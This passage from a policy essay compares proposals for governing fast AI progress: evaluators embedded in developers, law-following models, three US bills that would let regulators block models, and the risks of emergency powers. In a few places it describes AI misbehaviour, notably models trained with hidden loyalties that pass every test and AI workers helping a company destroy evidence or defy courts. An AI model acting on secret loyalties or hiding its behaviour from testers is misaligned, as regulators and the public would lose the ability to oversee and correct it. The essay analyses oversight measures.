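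In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose delaying most restrictions while spending almost any amount of public money on the ability to regulate later. They argue that recruiting experts and setting up secure channels for information takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will be too late. They favour reporting rules, protection for whistleblowers and a reserve corps of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency. The burden on companies would be small. They estimate that an abandoned US reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

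Winter and Bullock's strategy would shorten *N* and help officials make better decisions, but it would leave much of *D* in place. They support if-then rules, the kind of trigger described above, but deliberately leave out any broad expansion of emergency powers. If no rule were already in force, Congress would have to pass one during the crisis. By Winter and Bullock's count, only 27 bills became law in 2023.

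### Evaluators inside the companies

Officials would learn even more from people who work inside the developer. Chan and colleagues compare this with nuclear regulation and bank supervision, where government inspectors follow a company's work closely. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

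Evaluators with this access might notice a sudden acceleration within days, while a quarterly report might not reveal it for months. Explaining the acceleration would take longer. If AI advanced ten times as fast as it does today, an investigation as long as METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic would span about two years of progress at today's pace. A regulator would need the unredacted report, and preferably a warning before it was finished.

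The evaluators also cannot make a company stop. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A company that let evaluators in voluntarily can end the arrangement, and is most likely to do so when it has something to hide. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that the law should require independent monitors at every company.

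### Models that others can buy and that obey the law

Cotra suggests two ways to limit what a leading developer could do with its advantage. She considered keeping several companies at the same level instead, but a tighter race would leave each less time for safety work.

Her first remedy is to require a company to sell any model it uses internally. Rivals could then use the company's best model, police and auditors could protect themselves with it, and outside researchers could find its flaws, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. The company would lose most of the lead it gets from keeping a better model secret. But it would still own most of the chips, so it could run far more copies than it sold, and it might set a price that few customers could pay. If a model was too dangerous to sell, the company would have to either stop using it internally, which would slow its research, or release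 it and let criminals buy it.

The second remedy is to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to give the models secret loyalties. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that AI agents in high-stakes work, such as government, should be loyal to the people they serve but refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law for them. They also propose that the law place duties directly on the agents.

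This matters most for premise 5. A developer with millions of AI workers needs few human employees, so it has less to fear from an engineer who objects on grounds of conscience. If its AI refused to destroy evidence or help defy an injunction, the company would lose much of the labour it needed to resist. However, the models would have to determine what the law requires while courts are still arguing about it, as they did over the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic. The models could follow a simple rule of obeying an official order until a court suspends it, but they would then obey abusive orders too.

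Cotra says both remedies need a third party to check that the company has complied. Checking a model's loyalties is probably harder than checking whether it is on sale, which an evaluator can observe. A model trained to obey the company's chief executive might behave perfectly in every test.

### The three bills in Congress

Three bills would give the US government standing power to block dangerous models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced AI (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The table compares the bills, and its entry on the evidence required under the FRONTIER Act is based on the July version.

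| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block | Commerce Secretary | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary |
| On what evidence | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Failure to win approval, with independent organizations doing the tests | Tests by government evaluators against federal standards |
| At what point | When the risk is imminent | Before release | Before internal or external use |
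| Status on 5 December 2026 | Introduced in July, revised in November | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Under the July version, as described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development of AI as well as its sales. That goes further than the order against Fable 5, which did not restrict training.

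Its weakness is the evidence it requires. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that developers would have to report any loss of control over a model, even if it hurt nobody, but the government could act only on large events. An intelligence explosion might cause no visible damage until the developer was already very powerful, and until then its lawyers could argue that no catastrophe was imminent. ARI, an advocacy group, objected that the July bill let developers decide whether to release dangerous models, and that its market of private auditors would take years to set up.

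Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so delay would hurt the developer instead of the regulator. The regulator would lose this advantage if approval became automatic after a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes another proposed framework for letting developers release a model if CAISI did not finish its tests in time. Requiring approval before release also does little about models that a company never releases.

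The SAFE AI Act comes closest to answering premise 4. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

However, most of the act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in June 2027, the limits on growth would begin in December 2028. On the trend that Chan and colleagues extrapolate, AI would have become able to do months-long research projects about half a year earlier. They also calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, so nearly all of that acceleration could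 happen during an 18-month wait. Until the limits began, officials would have to rely on the emergency power, and the evaluators who could tell them when to use it might not be in place.

Making rules in advance only helps if Congress passes them before the acceleration begins, and Congress may also take a while to pass anything. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in the full House in December. He called the process "frustratingly slow," according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will control Congress from January and may find some Republican support, but that President Trump has resisted anything he thinks could hinder the industry. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor.

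### Abuse of emergency powers

A government that can halt a dangerous model can also use that power to punish a company for its opinions. Winter and Bullock use the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic to show why they left broad emergency powers out of their plan. In a real emergency, a government might need to act quickly to exclude a developer from military supply chains or force it to change a model, but in their view officials appeared to be doing this to punish a legal position in a contract negotiation. Chan and colleagues worry that a government could slow research at every company except one it favours. That would create the single dominant developer the law was supposed to prevent, and the developer would have the state's support.

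According to Freedom Bunker, the technology entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam similarly complains that Amodei's plan devotes pages to controlling AI but none to controlling the officials who would hold the switch.

Winter and Bullock reply that elected branches can supervise regulators, and that much of what they recommend, such as hiring better evaluators, gives officials little new power over anyone. The point about new power is convincing. The point about supervision is weaker in the United States, because they rely partly on the White House to supervise the agencies, and in February 2026 the order to stop using Anthropic's models came from the president. They also suggest allowing governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. This would protect against officials who wanted to use AI for abuse, but not against those who wanted to shut a company down.

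Automatic triggers offer some protection against abuse by officials that open-ended emergency powers do not. If the same published threshold applies to every developer, an official who wants to punish one of them has to change the rule for all or falsify a measurement. A court can also check a measurement more easily than a claim about national security. But this protection requires a narrow trigger, which is easier for a developer to avoid.

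### Rules that favour the leaders

Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors that small ones can't. Le Pogam thinks rules for frontier developers would let the existing leaders write the law and keep others out. In a paper, Bogen and co-authors also warn of "regulatory moats".

The companies try to influence the rules. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to legislators in October as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argues that the bill could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today, and that passing it might prevent stronger laws later. About six weeks later, Amodei's outline included government authority to block unsafe models.

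The usual reply is that high thresholds exempt start-ups. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earn at least $500 million a year. A waiting period could even help smaller rivals. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's does, the leader would have to wait while followers used their newest models immediately. This would weaken premise 2 if the followers had enough chips to take advantage. Foreign followers would benefit too, so Amodei wants tighter export controls alongside the waiting period.

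### Aiming at the wrong thing

A rule written in advance may address the wrong danger. Winter and Bullock's example is California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. Changing the threshold would have required another bill.

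The AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the incident that inspired it, the break-in at Hugging Face. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. That is about 9% of Anthropic's daily revenue at its October run rate, and far more than any fine in SB 53. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured tests. The Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased model and began inside a test.

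Winter and Bullock would let agencies define which models a law covers, because an agency can update a definition faster than Congress can amend a statute. This makes a rule less likely to go out of date, but it gives officials more discretion, and the Supreme Court has recently limited how much of this authority Congress can delegate. As a compromise, Congress could set the penalty's maximum size and duration and let the agency change the indicator.

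Legislators could also make each trigger expire after a few years unless they renewed it. Officials would then have to check whether the measure still made sense, and a badly aimed rule would do less lasting damage. But a divided Congress might let a good rule lapse shortly before it was needed.
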